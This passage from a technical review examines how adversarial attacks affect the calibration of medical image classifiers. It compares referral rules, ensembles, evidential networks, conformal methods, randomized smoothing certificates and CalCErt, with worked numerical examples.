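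$$P\big(\text{disease} \mid f(x) = r,\; g(x) = 1\big) = r$$

Their example is a model that reads a CT scan and predicts whether the patient will develop lung cancer within six years. Of the accepted patients given a 70% risk, 70% should develop it. The condition does not apply to rejected patients.

Fisch and colleagues want the selector to reject cases whose predicted risk is unreliable, even if the model's confidence is high. Usual referral rules instead reject cases with low confidence. A patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer is an uncertain case, but they would keep it because a doctor who knows that the figure is reliable can plan care around it.

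Rejecting low-confidence predictions can leave the accepted ones badly miscalibrated. Suppose a hospital accepts only the predictions that the hypothetical classifier described earlier makes with 0.95 confidence. Among the 1,000 attacked images, the hospital then accepts 100 wrong diagnoses instead of 370. But only 75% of the accepted predictions are correct, so the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy remains.

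Fisch and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a second network, the selector, to choose which cases to accept. They alter the training data in many ways to imitate changes the model might encounter in use, and they penalize miscalibration among the accepted cases. A minimum acceptance rate stops the selector from rejecting nearly everyone. Across several image tasks and the lung cancer task, this reduced calibration error, summarized over different acceptance rates, by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules such as rejecting low-confidence cases. They designed and tested the selector for data changes that were not chosen to fool the model. An attacker can search for inputs on which the selector fails, so these gains may not hold under attack.

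### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities, and disagreement among them can show that the average is unreliable. Suppose three networks give atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, probabilities of 95%, 95% and 5%. The average is 65%, the same as if all three had said 65%. A measure called mutual information tells the two situations apart:

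$$I = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is 0 for a fully confident prediction and largest for a uniform one. With two classes, $I$ is about 0.45 for the three networks that disagree and 0 for the three that agree on 65%.

An attack defeats this signal if it fools all the networks in the same way, which is common because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same fragile features. Wiedeman and Wang tried to prevent this in an ensemble of three ECG classifiers. They used decorrelation, which meant training the networks one after another and penalizing each new network if its internal features could be predicted from those of the earlier ones. They also split the ECG by frequency (partitioning). The first network received the whole ECG, and the other two received complementary frequency bands. Neither method requires attacked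 examples during training.

They tested the ensemble on single-channel ECGs with four classes and on twelve-channel ECGs with nine classes. The attacker knew all three networks and switched from one to the next at every step. On the single-channel ECGs, its accuracy on unattacked inputs was 85.6%, compared with 83.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Under PGD at a strength of 50, on the study's own scale, its accuracy fell to 5.6%, so the ensemble hardly protected the diagnosis. But it flagged an average of 68% of its errors as uncertain across all possible cutoffs for uncertainty, compared with 16% for the ordinary ensemble and 23% for an adversarially trained one.

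The table shows the errors that would reach a patient without a referral, as a percentage of all single-channel ECGs. These figures combine the error rates with the shares flagged.

| Ensemble | Clean | PGD, 10 | PGD, 50 | PGD, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 | 28 | 82 | 85 |
| Adversarially trained | 14 | 18 | 36 | 64 |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 12 | 24 | 30 | 32 |

Adversarial training works best against the weak attack, whose strength matches the one used in training, and the decorrelated ensemble works best against stronger attacks. But the decorrelated ensemble leaves clinicians much more work. At an attack strength of 50, it refers 67% of the ECGs and is both certain and right on about 3%, so its safety under strong attack comes almost entirely from the clinicians. The adversarially trained ensemble refers about 17% and is both certain and right on about 47%.

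On the twelve-channel ECGs, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 80.3% to 58.4%, while the decorrelated ensemble kept it at 80.3%. However, with the ensemble, the share of clean ECGs on which the classifier was either certain and right or uncertain and wrong fell from 77.9% to 71.5%, so its certainty would be less useful to clinicians when there is no attack.

Wiedeman and Wang also simulated referring a limited number of ECGs to clinicians, whom they assumed were always right. They attacked half of the ECGs, using the weakest attack on half of those and stronger ones on the rest, then referred the least certain cases. On the twelve-channel data, the decorrelated ensemble left the fewest misclassified cases overall, but on clean data it was slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble. They did not measure calibration in any of these experiments, only how well uncertainty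 separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Evidential networks

Evidential networks, such as those trained with EV-AT, aim to provide a similar signal from a single network. They turn the evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class into probabilities as follows:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

The numbers $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are. A larger $S$ concentrates the distribution more narrowly around $p$. With evidence of 8 for pneumothorax and 2 for no finding, the probability of pneumothorax is 9/12, or 75%. With evidence of 2 and 0, it is 3/4, also 75%, but $S$ is 4 instead of 12. A hospital could accept the first prediction and refer the second to a clinician.

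*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) reported that an evidential network was clearly more robust to adversarial attacks on two benchmarks. Kopetzki and colleagues later tested it along with three other kinds of Dirichlet network and found that none gave a reliable uncertainty signal under attack. They scored how well low uncertainty picked out the correct predictions. For the evidential network on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 97.9 out of 100 on clean images to 57.2 under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2, and to 10.2 with a budget of 0.5. Part of this fall reflects lower accuracy, because the score drops when few predictions are correct. But uncertainty also failed to reveal the attacks, since attacked images often had about the same uncertainty as the originals, even though the attacks targeted only the label.

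Newer methods train networks to keep their evidence stable under attack. Sournac and colleagues found that removing EV-AT's penalty for changes in evidence under attack reduced average accuracy over clean and attacked images from 71.5% to 20.1%. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training of evidential networks is also sensitive to the strength of the penalty on evidence for wrong classes, and can become ineffective.

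Sournac and colleagues also measured what share of inputs adversarially trained models could accept if at most 5% of the accepted inputs could be misclassified. A health classifier would refer the rest to a clinician. Under AutoAttack, three strong earlier models could accept only 18% to 26% of CIFAR-10 images. They classified about half of the attacked images correctly, so ranking every correct classification above every wrong one would have let them accept more than half. EV-AT accepted substantially more than these three models.

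An evidential classifier can also serve as a separate detector. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) measures how much a network's outputs change when the image is flipped, blurred or compressed, then uses such a classifier to label the image as clean or as one of five kinds of attack. It reports an AUROC of 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs. Because the detector learns to recognize specific kinds of attack, this result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect new ones.

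### Venn-Abers and conformal predictors

A Venn-Abers predictor gives an interval for the risk instead of a single number. It adds the new patient to a calibration set of earlier patients whose scores and diagnoses are known, once as healthy and once as sick, and each time fits a curve of risk against score that never decreases. The two curves give a lower risk $p_0$ and an upper risk $p_1$ for the new patient.

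The interval is wide if one patient can move the curve a lot. Suppose the curve pools the new patient with 99 earlier ones, 80 of them sick. The two risks are 80/100 and 81/100, so the interval is one percentage point wide. If it pools the patient with only four earlier ones, three of them sick, the risks are 3/5 and 4/5, and the interval is 20 points wide.

Peck, Goossens and Saeys (2020), in *Detecting adversarial manipulation using inductive Venn-ABERS predictors*, reject a prediction when its probability interval is too wide. In two-class image tasks, they report that the method stayed accurate on clean images and resisted attacks, including one they designed against it. They describe its robustness as competitive with that of standard adversarial training, and say it needs much less computation.

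The resistance that Peck and colleagues found is an experimental result for the attacks they ran, and the mathematical guarantee does not explain it. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the interval contains a calibrated prediction if the data are exchangeable, which means that the calibration patients and the new patient would be equally likely in any order. An attacker who alters only the new patient's image breaks this assumption. The interval also depends on the image only through its score. If an attack gives a sick patient's image the same score as the images of hundreds of healthy patients, the interval will be narrow and the estimated risk low.

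Conformal predictors also rely on exchangeability but give a set of possible labels. For each label, the method scores how unusual the patient would be if that label were correct, and compares the score with those of the calibration patients. Suppose 40 of 99 calibration patients are at least as unusual as the new patient labelled "pneumothorax". That label gets a value of 41/100, because the new patient is counted too. If only two are at least as unusual as the new patient labelled "no finding", that label gets 3/100. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the set keeps labels with values above 0.05, so it contains only "pneumothorax". A set with two labels, or none, is a reason to refer the patient. On exchangeable data, the set misses the correct label at most 5% of the time in the long run. Sournac and colleagues warn that conformal methods may become unreliable under attack, as one would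 expect when the patients are no longer exchangeable.

### Referral in an invented clinic

A hypothetical clinic processes 10,000 images a year, 100 of which an attacker has altered. Its model diagnoses 9,000 of the 9,900 clean images correctly. The clinic refers cases below a confidence threshold to a clinician, including 1% of the correct diagnoses on clean images and 30% of the 900 wrong ones. Of the 100 altered images, 40 get a wrong diagnosis that passes the threshold, a rate close to CCAT's result on house numbers.

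| Images | Referred | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (9,900) | 360 | 8,910 | 630 |
| Attacked (100) | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| All (10,000) | 410 | 8,920 | 670 |

The referral rate is 4.1%, and 93.0% of the accepted diagnoses are correct. However, half of the attacked images are not referred, and only 10 of those 50 are diagnosed correctly. Most of the benefit comes from clean images, where referrals catch 270 errors, while they catch only 50 attacked images.

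A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also refer many more clean images. If it caught 20 more of the wrong diagnoses on attacked images and referred another 10% of the clean images, clinicians would read 990 more clean images, about 50 for each extra attack caught. Some of those readings would correct ordinary errors, so the clinic might still want them, but rare attacks alone would hardly justify the extra work.

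### Attacks on the referral system

An attacker who knows about the threshold can aim for wrong answers with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues used such attacks in both training and testing. This preparation helps: on house numbers, CCAT had an error rate of 39.1%, compared with 73.0% and 91.0% for two detectors without this training. A single attack run would have understated CCAT's error rate, since the most successful run produced only 23.6% and it took the combination of seven attacks with 84 restarts to reach 39.1%. Wiedeman and Wang's attacks targeted the diagnosis without trying to keep the three networks in agreement, so their ensemble has not been tested in this way.

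Defenders of referral can correctly reply that adding a threshold to a hospital's existing model never increases the errors that get through without referral. But replacing an adversarially trained model with one trained for low confidence can increase them. On CIFAR-10, CCAT let through more errors than adversarial training did under the attack that both had trained for.

The opposite attack lowers confidence on as many images as possible and overloads clinicians with referrals. Kopetzki and colleagues designed attacks that make ordinary inputs look unfamiliar to a model, though they did not study clinics. If an attacker did this to 2,000 of the invented clinic's clean images, yearly referrals would rise from 410 to about 2,340, and reading time, at five minutes each, from 34 hours to 195. Training for low confidence may make this attack easier, because it makes the model's confidence drop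 sharply after a small perturbation.

Flooding is at least visible, and it leads to delay instead of a wrong diagnosis. A clinic that notices the surge can switch the model off and go back to reading every image itself. This is a reasonable response for many conditions, but a weaker one for emergencies, where a delay can be fatal, and for clinics that bought the model because they had too few readers.

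The clinic might instead lower its threshold, which would let more attacked images through, or cap referrals at a fixed number and read the least confident cases first. The second choice would help the attacker, because the 2,000 altered images could fill all 410 referral places, and most of the 270 ordinary errors that clinicians used to catch would go unread.

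## The case for a guaranteed limit on miscalibration

The evidence for adversarial training and for referral comes from tests in which researchers attack a model and count the resulting errors. These tests show only how the model performs against the attacks tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, including those nobody has tried.

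Calibration arguably needs a proven limit more than the label does. A label attack either changes the diagnosis or fails, but one calibration attack can improve a model's ECE while another makes it worse, as the earlier results on everyday photographs showed. Testers would have to find the worst combination of attacks across a whole group of patients, and they could never be sure they had found it.

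### How randomized smoothing protects the label

Most certificates for large networks rely on randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a more stable one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on them, and returns the most common class. The noise for each value in the image is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

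An attacker who adds a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $R$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by that distance. If $R$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes stay the same. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case exactly. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies originally voted for a class, its share $p'$ after the attack satisfies

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \le p' \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

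Here $\Phi(u)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $u$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. In a two-class task, the label cannot change as long as the lower limit stays above one half, which gives a certified radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If 90% of the noisy copies of a radiograph are classified as pneumothorax and $\sigma$ is 0.25, no perturbation smaller than 0.32 can change the diagnosis. At 99%, the radius is 0.58. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to any size or design.

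The true vote share is unknown, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, by Emde, Pinto and colleagues, uses 100,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all the votes agree, the radius is at most about 3.8$\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.25$ that is 0.95, which is why their models with this noise level certify no images at a radius of 1.0. If the votes are too close, the classifier abstains, and a hospital could send those images to a clinician.

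More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' best model for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of clean images correctly. It was certifiably right on 49%, meaning the label was correct and no perturbation within the radius could change it. Their best model for a radius of 2.0 was right on 57% and certifiably right on 19%.

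### From the label to the confidence

A label can be certified even when the prediction is very uncertain. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a two-class model that assigns 95% of the noisy copies of an input to the same class, but each with a confidence barely above 50%. The certified radius is still large because a prediction with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%.

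They therefore average the network's confidence over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. The limits above also hold for this average, with $p$ as the average probability of a class. If the average confidence is 90% and $\sigma = 0.5$, an attack with a budget of 0.25 can move it only to between 78% and 96%.

The same calculation can guarantee that an attack won't change a treatment decision. The earlier patient had a predicted risk of 15% and a treatment threshold of 10%. If the 15% came from a classifier smoothed with $\sigma = 0.5$, an attack would need an $\ell_2$ budget of at least 0.12 to push the risk below 10%. With a budget of 0.1, the risk would stay between 10.8% and 20.1%, so the doctor would treat the patient whatever the attack, which no attack test can guarantee.

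These limits are often wider than necessary because they use only the average. Suppose every noisy copy gives a class a probability of exactly 55%. Shifting the cloud slightly can hardly change the average, but the formula has to allow for a network that gives 100% to some copies and 0% to the rest. Kumar and colleagues tighten the limit by recording what share $p_j$ of the copies has a confidence of at least $s_j$, for a series of rising levels. Each share is a vote, so it obeys the limit for votes, and adding up the levels gives a limit for the average:

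$$\bar z(x+\delta) \ge \sum_{j} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right), \qquad s_0 = 0$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a budget of 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the simple limit guarantees only that the 55% stays at or above 35%, while the refined limit guarantees about 54%. The refined limit was also clearly better in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### The certified Brier score

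Limits on the classifier's confidence for each patient don't show how well confidence matches accuracy across a group. Emde and colleagues therefore combine the limits for individual images into a worst-case miscalibration for the whole test set. They include only images whose predicted label is certified at the chosen radius, so an attacker can change how confident each prediction is but not whether it is right.

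For the Brier score, finding the worst case is easy. The attacker does the most damage by lowering the confidence of every correct prediction to its lower limit $l_n$ and raising that of every wrong prediction to its upper limit $u_n$:

$$\text{certified Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{correct}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right)$$

Suppose a test set has two correct predictions, whose confidence can each range from 0.70 to 0.95, and one wrong prediction, whose confidence can range from 0.50 to 0.80. The worst possible score is $(0.30^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.80^2)/3 = 0.273$. If the limits on confidence are valid, no attack within the radius can produce a higher score on these three images.

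### Why the worst-case calibration error is harder

Opposite errors can cancel within a bin, so an attacker who wants a high ECE has to decide which predictions to put in the same bin. The table shows three possible attacks on the same three predictions, with bins that end at 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

| Two correct predictions | Wrong prediction | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.273 | 0.07 |
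| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.215 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.205 | 0.42 |

The first attack gives the worst Brier score but a low ECE, because all three predictions fall in the top bin, where the underconfidence of the correct ones largely cancels the overconfidence of the wrong one. The third attack lowers the wrong prediction's confidence just enough to move it into the middle bin. This improves the Brier score but raises the ECE to 0.42, because errors in different bins don't cancel.

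One can check every case when there are only three predictions. With 2,000 predictions and 15 bins, the number of possible assignments has more than 2,300 digits, although the limits on confidence rule out many of them. Emde and colleagues use an algorithm called ADMM, which first lets each prediction belong partly to several bins and then gradually forces it into one. The algorithm takes less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions. They call the largest ECE it finds the approximate certified calibration error, or ACCE.

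The ACCE is not a strict limit, because the solver finds an assignment that the limits on confidence allow, but a better search might find one with a higher ECE. The gap can be large, since another search method in the same experiments sometimes fell about 0.2 short of the solver's result. The ACCE can also be too high, because smoothing's limits allow for the worst possible network, and a real attack on the actual network may never reach them. Emde and colleagues' derivation assumes that an attack can reach them.

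The certified Brier score gives a strict limit on the ECE. The ECE cannot exceed the average gap between confidence and correctness, because cancellation between gaps can only lower it. That average cannot exceed the square root of the average squared gap. The ECE is therefore at most the square root of the certified Brier score, which is 0.52 in the example, compared with a true worst case of 0.42. The limit is looser at small radii. At a radius of 0.05, one of the CIFAR-10 models has an ACCE of 10.9% and a certified Brier score of 8.7%, so its strict limit is 29.5%.

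### Adversarial calibration training

Emde and colleagues also use these worst cases for training. Adversarial calibration training perturbs a whole batch of images to make it as miscalibrated as possible, measured by the Brier score or the ACCE, instead of attacking each image's label. The network is then trained on the perturbed images with their correct labels and the ordinary loss. The ACCE version needs large batches (2,048 images in the CIFAR-10 experiments) because calibration error is a property of a group of images.

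They started from smoothed networks that had already been adversarially trained and trained them for ten more passes through the data. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, where lower is better. For each method, it shows the best result among models whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the highest. The middle row of each block is a control in which the extra passes used ordinary adversarial training.

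| Measure | Training | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCE | Original model | 10.90 | 27.83 | 49.30 | 56.36 |
| ACCE | Extra ordinary training | 9.99 | 27.15 | 42.72 | 51.71 |
| ACCE | Calibration training (ACCE) | 10.06 | 27.22 | 42.16 | 47.08 |
| Certified Brier | Original model | 8.70 | 10.94 | 28.88 | 36.25 |
| Certified Brier | Extra ordinary training | 8.09 | 10.12 | 20.86 | 31.89 |
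| Certified Brier | Calibration training (ACCE) | 8.82 | 10.73 | 20.94 | 24.87 |

At a radius of 1.0, calibration training lowered the ACCE from 56.36% to 47.08% and the certified Brier score from 36.25% to 24.87%. In the control, extra training alone produced half of the improvement in ACCE and more than a third of the improvement in the Brier score. At a radius of 0.5, extra training alone produced nearly all of the improvement in ACCE and improved the Brier score slightly more than calibration training did. The new method therefore has a clear advantage only at the largest radius and almost none at small ones.

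The results on other image sets are mixed. On photographs of house numbers, calibration training helped at every radius, lowering the ACCE from 14.31% to 11.40% at 0.05 and from 60.18% to 49.68% at 1.0. On ImageNet, which is closer in size to medical images, it changed the ACCE by only one or two percentage points. For example, the ACCE at a radius of 1.0 fell from 66.09% to 64.99%.

Even the improved figures would be of little use in a clinic. With an ACCE of 47%, an attack might leave stated confidence and actual accuracy almost 50 points apart on average, and the strict limit from the Brier score is about the same. The calculation also leaves out every image whose label the model could not certify. At a radius of 1.0, the CIFAR-10 models in the table were certifiably right on only 35% to 38% of the images. Patients with uncertified images would have no guarantee, and their images are probably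 the least clear-cut.

Certifying labels and certifying calibration can also conflict. Emde and colleagues found that models with high certified accuracy tended to have good certified calibration at small radii but poor certified calibration at large radii. They suggest that a label can withstand a large perturbation only if the top class is far ahead of the runner-up, and that training for such wide margins may make a model overconfident, but they leave the cause for future work. If they are right, a hospital that wants protection against large perturbations would have to weaken one guarantee to strengthen the other.

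### The cost of a guarantee

Smoothing takes a lot of computation. A clinic that processes 10,000 images a year would have to run its network a billion times if it used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. In the study by Emde and colleagues, smoothing took about 3,200 of the roughly 5,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a less demanding substitute that sometimes wrongly approves a prediction as robust but keeps the expected rate of such mistakes below a chosen level. The developers tune it on unlabelled clean images, and the guarantee requires only that the patient's image, before any attack, be exchangeable with these. The guarantee therefore still holds when an attacker alters the new patient's image, unlike those of Venn-Abers and conformal predictors.

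The guaranteed rate is an average over all patients and does not hold for each disease separately. If a hospital allows a false-approval rate of 1% and a disease affects 5% of its patients, all the false approvals could fall on patients with that disease, 20% of whom would then be falsely approved. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of tuning images, so the overall rate can exceed 1% for a particular set.

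### CalCErt, a bound for medical images

CalCErt, a method from Fillioux and colleagues, does not use smoothing. It works on any trained network whose gradients one can compute and requires no retraining, so a hospital could apply it to a model it already uses. It gives a separate limit for each confidence bin.

To derive the limit, take the images in one bin. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy on such images and $c'$ its average confidence after an attack. The aim is to limit the gap between them. The developers can observe the accuracy $\hat a$ and the average confidence $\hat c$ on a clean test set. Going from $a$ to $c'$ by way of these two observed values gives

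$$|a - c'| \le |\hat a - \hat c| + |a - \hat a| + |\hat c - c'|$$

The first term is the calibration gap on clean images. The second is the sampling error, which Hoeffding's inequality limits for $n$ images with probability $1-\alpha$. The third is the change in confidence caused by the attack. If the confidence changes by at most $s$ for each unit of perturbation, an attack of $\ell_2$ size $R$ can change it by at most $sR$. The bound is therefore

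$$\text{gap under attack} \le |\hat a - \hat c| + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}} + sR$$

Suppose a bin has a clean gap of 0.05, 100 images, a slope of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1. At 95% probability, the sampling term is 0.136, so the limit is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.08 = 0.266. The attack contributes less than a third of this, and the sampling term contributes about half. With 1,000 images in the bin, the limit would be 0.173.

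Reducing the sampling term to 0.02 would take about 4,600 images in each bin, more than many medical test sets contain in total. Measuring calibration without bins can take far more data. Even without an attacker, *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about ten million samples to certify a model's calibration error to within about 0.02.

Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt on eleven medical tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of small, standardized medical images, using a radius of 0.1 and several kinds of perturbation. They report coverage, which reflects how often the limit held, and tightness, which reflects how close the limit was to the observed gap. Both measures are needed because a limit of 1 would always hold but would be useless. When the test images resembled those used to calculate the limits, coverage was between 0.90 and 0.99, well above the baseline methods.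 Tightness was competitive with the baselines, so CalCErt did not achieve its coverage just by setting very loose limits.

Coverage was much lower when the images came from a different distribution. This is a serious weakness for hospitals because a new scanner or patient group can change both the clean gap and the slope. A hospital would need its own labelled images to recalculate the limits.

### Whether the CalCErt bound is a guarantee

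The inequality is correct if $s$ is an upper limit on the slope for every image within the radius. CalCErt instead uses the size of the gradient at the original image, which can be much smaller than the slope a short distance away. This is especially likely when confidence is high, because softmax flattens near 100%.

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 99%, and a perturbation can lower that probability's logit by 60 per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. At a radius of 0.1, an attack can lower the logit from 4.6 to −1.4. The probability of the correct diagnosis then falls to 20%, and the model gives the wrong one with 80% confidence. Using the slope of the probability at the original image would give an incorrect limit, because that slope is only 60 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.59, which implies that the probability cannot fall below 93%. The slope is steepest at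 a probability of 50%, where it is 15. Using that value would give a valid limit of 1.5 on the change in probability, but this is useless because a probability can never change by more than 1.

Cohen and colleagues say that finding the true maximum slope is intractable for general neural networks. Fillioux and colleagues explain that limits on the slope that hold for all inputs are quick to compute but very loose, while more accurate local limits are impractical for modern networks. Training a network to have a low slope would tighten the limits, but CalCErt is meant for models that are already trained.

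Even with a true maximum slope, the limit can fail if an attack changes the predicted labels. The limit assumes that the model's accuracy $a$ stays the same under attack, and Hoeffding's inequality covers only the chance error in measuring $a$ on clean images. Suppose a two-class model gives 100 images a confidence of 55% and is right on 50 of them, so that the clean gap is 0.05 as before. With a true slope of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1, an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class from 55% to 47% on those 50 images, which makes the model wrong on all 100. Its average confidence is still 54%, so the gap is 0.54, about twice the calculated limit of 0.266. The attack could not change the labels of predictions with a confidence above 58%, but only if the maximum slope held throughout the radius.

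Fillioux and colleagues state that CalCErt does not guarantee accuracy under attack, and that a model can stay calibrated while misclassifying images. That is true, but because calibration compares confidence with accuracy, a limit on miscalibration must account for how far accuracy can fall. They describe joint guarantees for accuracy and calibration as an important direction for future work.

The bound also applies only if every image stays in the bin it had before the attack. A doctor sees only the confidence after the attack, so they cannot know the original bin. Suppose a model gives 100 images a confidence of 80% and is right on 80 of them. An attacker who knows which predictions are right lowers the confidence of those to 72% and raises the confidence of the wrong ones to 88%. Each confidence has moved by only 8 points, and the average over the original bin is 75%, 5 points from the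 accuracy. But every prediction now at 88% is wrong. With bins a tenth wide, the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.40. Emde and colleagues' worst case includes attacks of this kind because it allows predictions to change bins.

The radius of 0.1 is also very small. MedMNIST's standard images are 28 by 28 pixels, and larger versions go up to 224 by 224. Fillioux and colleagues do not state which size they used. If the values run from 0 to 1, spreading the allowed change evenly over a 28 by 28 greyscale image changes each value by about 0.9 of a level on the usual 256-level scale. On a 224 by 224 colour image, each value changes by less than a tenth of a level, which rounding would erase if the result were saved as an ordinary image file. An attacker limited to whole levels could change at most 650 values by one level each, which is most of the 784 values in the small greyscale image but fewer than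 one in 200 of those in the large colour one.

Ma and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their chest radiograph model almost to zero with a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 of an intensity level. On a 224 by 224 colour image, such changes have an $\ell_2$ size of up to 0.46, more than four times CalCErt's radius of 0.1. A certificate at that radius would therefore not cover this attack, which is one of the weakest in the medical literature.

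The reported coverage does not settle these doubts because Fillioux and colleagues measured it by perturbing images and checking whether the limit held. A coverage of 0.95 is useful evidence about those perturbations, but a certificate is supposed to make such tests unnecessary. Fillioux and colleagues present CalCErt as an exploration of how to extend certification to calibration, not as a definitive solution. For now, a hospital could use its limits as a warning that some bins are fragile, but not as proof that the others are safe.

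Smoothing could repair part of the bound. If a developer smooths a classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$, its confidence can never change by more than about 0.8 per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. The slope in the worked example would then be a proven limit, and the 0.266 would be valid for images with labels certified at a radius of 0.1, as long as the images stayed grouped by their clean confidence. But the hospital would have to run the classifier on noisy copies of each image, and the network would have to recognize disease through noise with a standard deviation of about 127 grey levels. Emde and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers only on images of everyday objects, clothing and house numbers, so it is unclear how many faint signs of disease they would still detect.

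## Does protecting the predicted label also protect the confidence?

No certificate yet bounds miscalibration tightly enough for clinical use, so a hospital that wanted a defended model would probably choose an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training is meant to protect the predicted label, and researchers disagree about whether it also makes the confidence more trustworthy, partly because they measure different things.

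### Findings that seem to conflict

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with undefended models of the same designs. The comparison covered clean images and images attacked with PGD or Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. The adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images, but not always better calibrated.

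Most of the leaderboard's early CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were underconfident on clean images. Their average ECE was 0.21, and one model's was 0.70, compared with 0.04 for an undefended model. Models trained against $\ell_2$ attacks could be better calibrated than undefended ones, but that advantage disappeared after temperature scaling.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025) tested 326 models on clean ImageNet photographs. In 11 pairs of undefended and adversarially trained models, the adversarially trained ones had a higher average calibration error (0.0068 compared with 0.0056), though the difference could easily be chance (p < 0.2). Across all 326 models, calibration did not correlate significantly with robustness to attack. But when they repeated the comparison on three older designs, similar to those in the earlier work, adversarial training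 reduced the average ECE from 0.272 to 0.088.

### How these findings fit together

One reason is that "overconfident" has two meanings. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence, $o$, as the average confidence of a model's wrong predictions, and underconfidence, $u$, as the average amount by which the confidence of its right predictions falls short of 100%. The more usual definition compares average confidence with accuracy. For a model with accuracy $q$, the two are related as follows:

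$$\text{average confidence} - q = o\,(1-q) - u\,q$$

In a perfectly calibrated model the two terms cancel, so lowering $o$ doesn't always improve calibration, as two invented ten-class models show:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 98% | 85% | 97.4% |
| Defended | 85% | 70% | 45% | 66.3% |

The defended model is much less confident in its errors, so it is less overconfident in the first sense. But its average confidence is 19 percentage points below its accuracy, so its ECE is at least 0.19. The undefended model's average confidence is only 2 points above its accuracy. A clinic could still benefit from the defended model's low confidence on errors, because a rule that refers low-confidence cases would catch more of them. But a doctor who believed the displayed confidence scores would trust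 the model too little.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on how well calibrated the undefended model was. If training lowers confidence by 10 points relative to accuracy, a model that was 12 points overconfident ends up only 2 points overconfident, but one that was 1 point overconfident ends up 9 points underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that recent image classifiers were already underconfident on clean photographs. The 11 pairs include several recent designs, which may have had little overconfidence for adversarial training to remove.

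The result on the three older designs may have a different cause. In another check, Hesse and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.040 for five undefended networks, including a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. If those two were also among the three older designs, the third design, a Wide ResNet, must have had an ECE of at least 0.62 for the three to average 0.272. Overconfidence alone cannot explain an error that large, since a model that is right on 80% of images can be at most 20 points overconfident on average. The undefended Wide ResNet was probably very underconfident. In that case, much of the apparent benefit of adversarial training came from one unusual model and had little to do with reducing overconfidence.

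Also, the figures of 0.0056 and 0.0068 are each the square root of the ECE multiplied by a second error, calculated class by class, so they are not ECEs themselves. With 1,000 classes, most class probabilities are close to zero, so the second error is probably tiny. For example, an ECE of 0.09 and a class-by-class error of 0.0004 would give 0.006. The combined measure would also stay the same if the ECE doubled and the other error halved.

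A table in Grabinski and colleagues' paper is poor evidence that adversarial training improves calibration on clean images, although it appears to show a much clearer benefit than their conclusion claims. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it gives an average ECE of 0.67 for undefended models and 0.19 for defended ones. The defended figure is close to the leaderboard average of 0.21, but the undefended figure cannot be an ordinary ECE. Most of the undefended models were about 95% accurate and highly confident, so the average gap between their confidence and accuracy must have been small. The paper's general formula for ECE also covers a version that uses the largest gap in any group of predictions, which might explain the 0.67.

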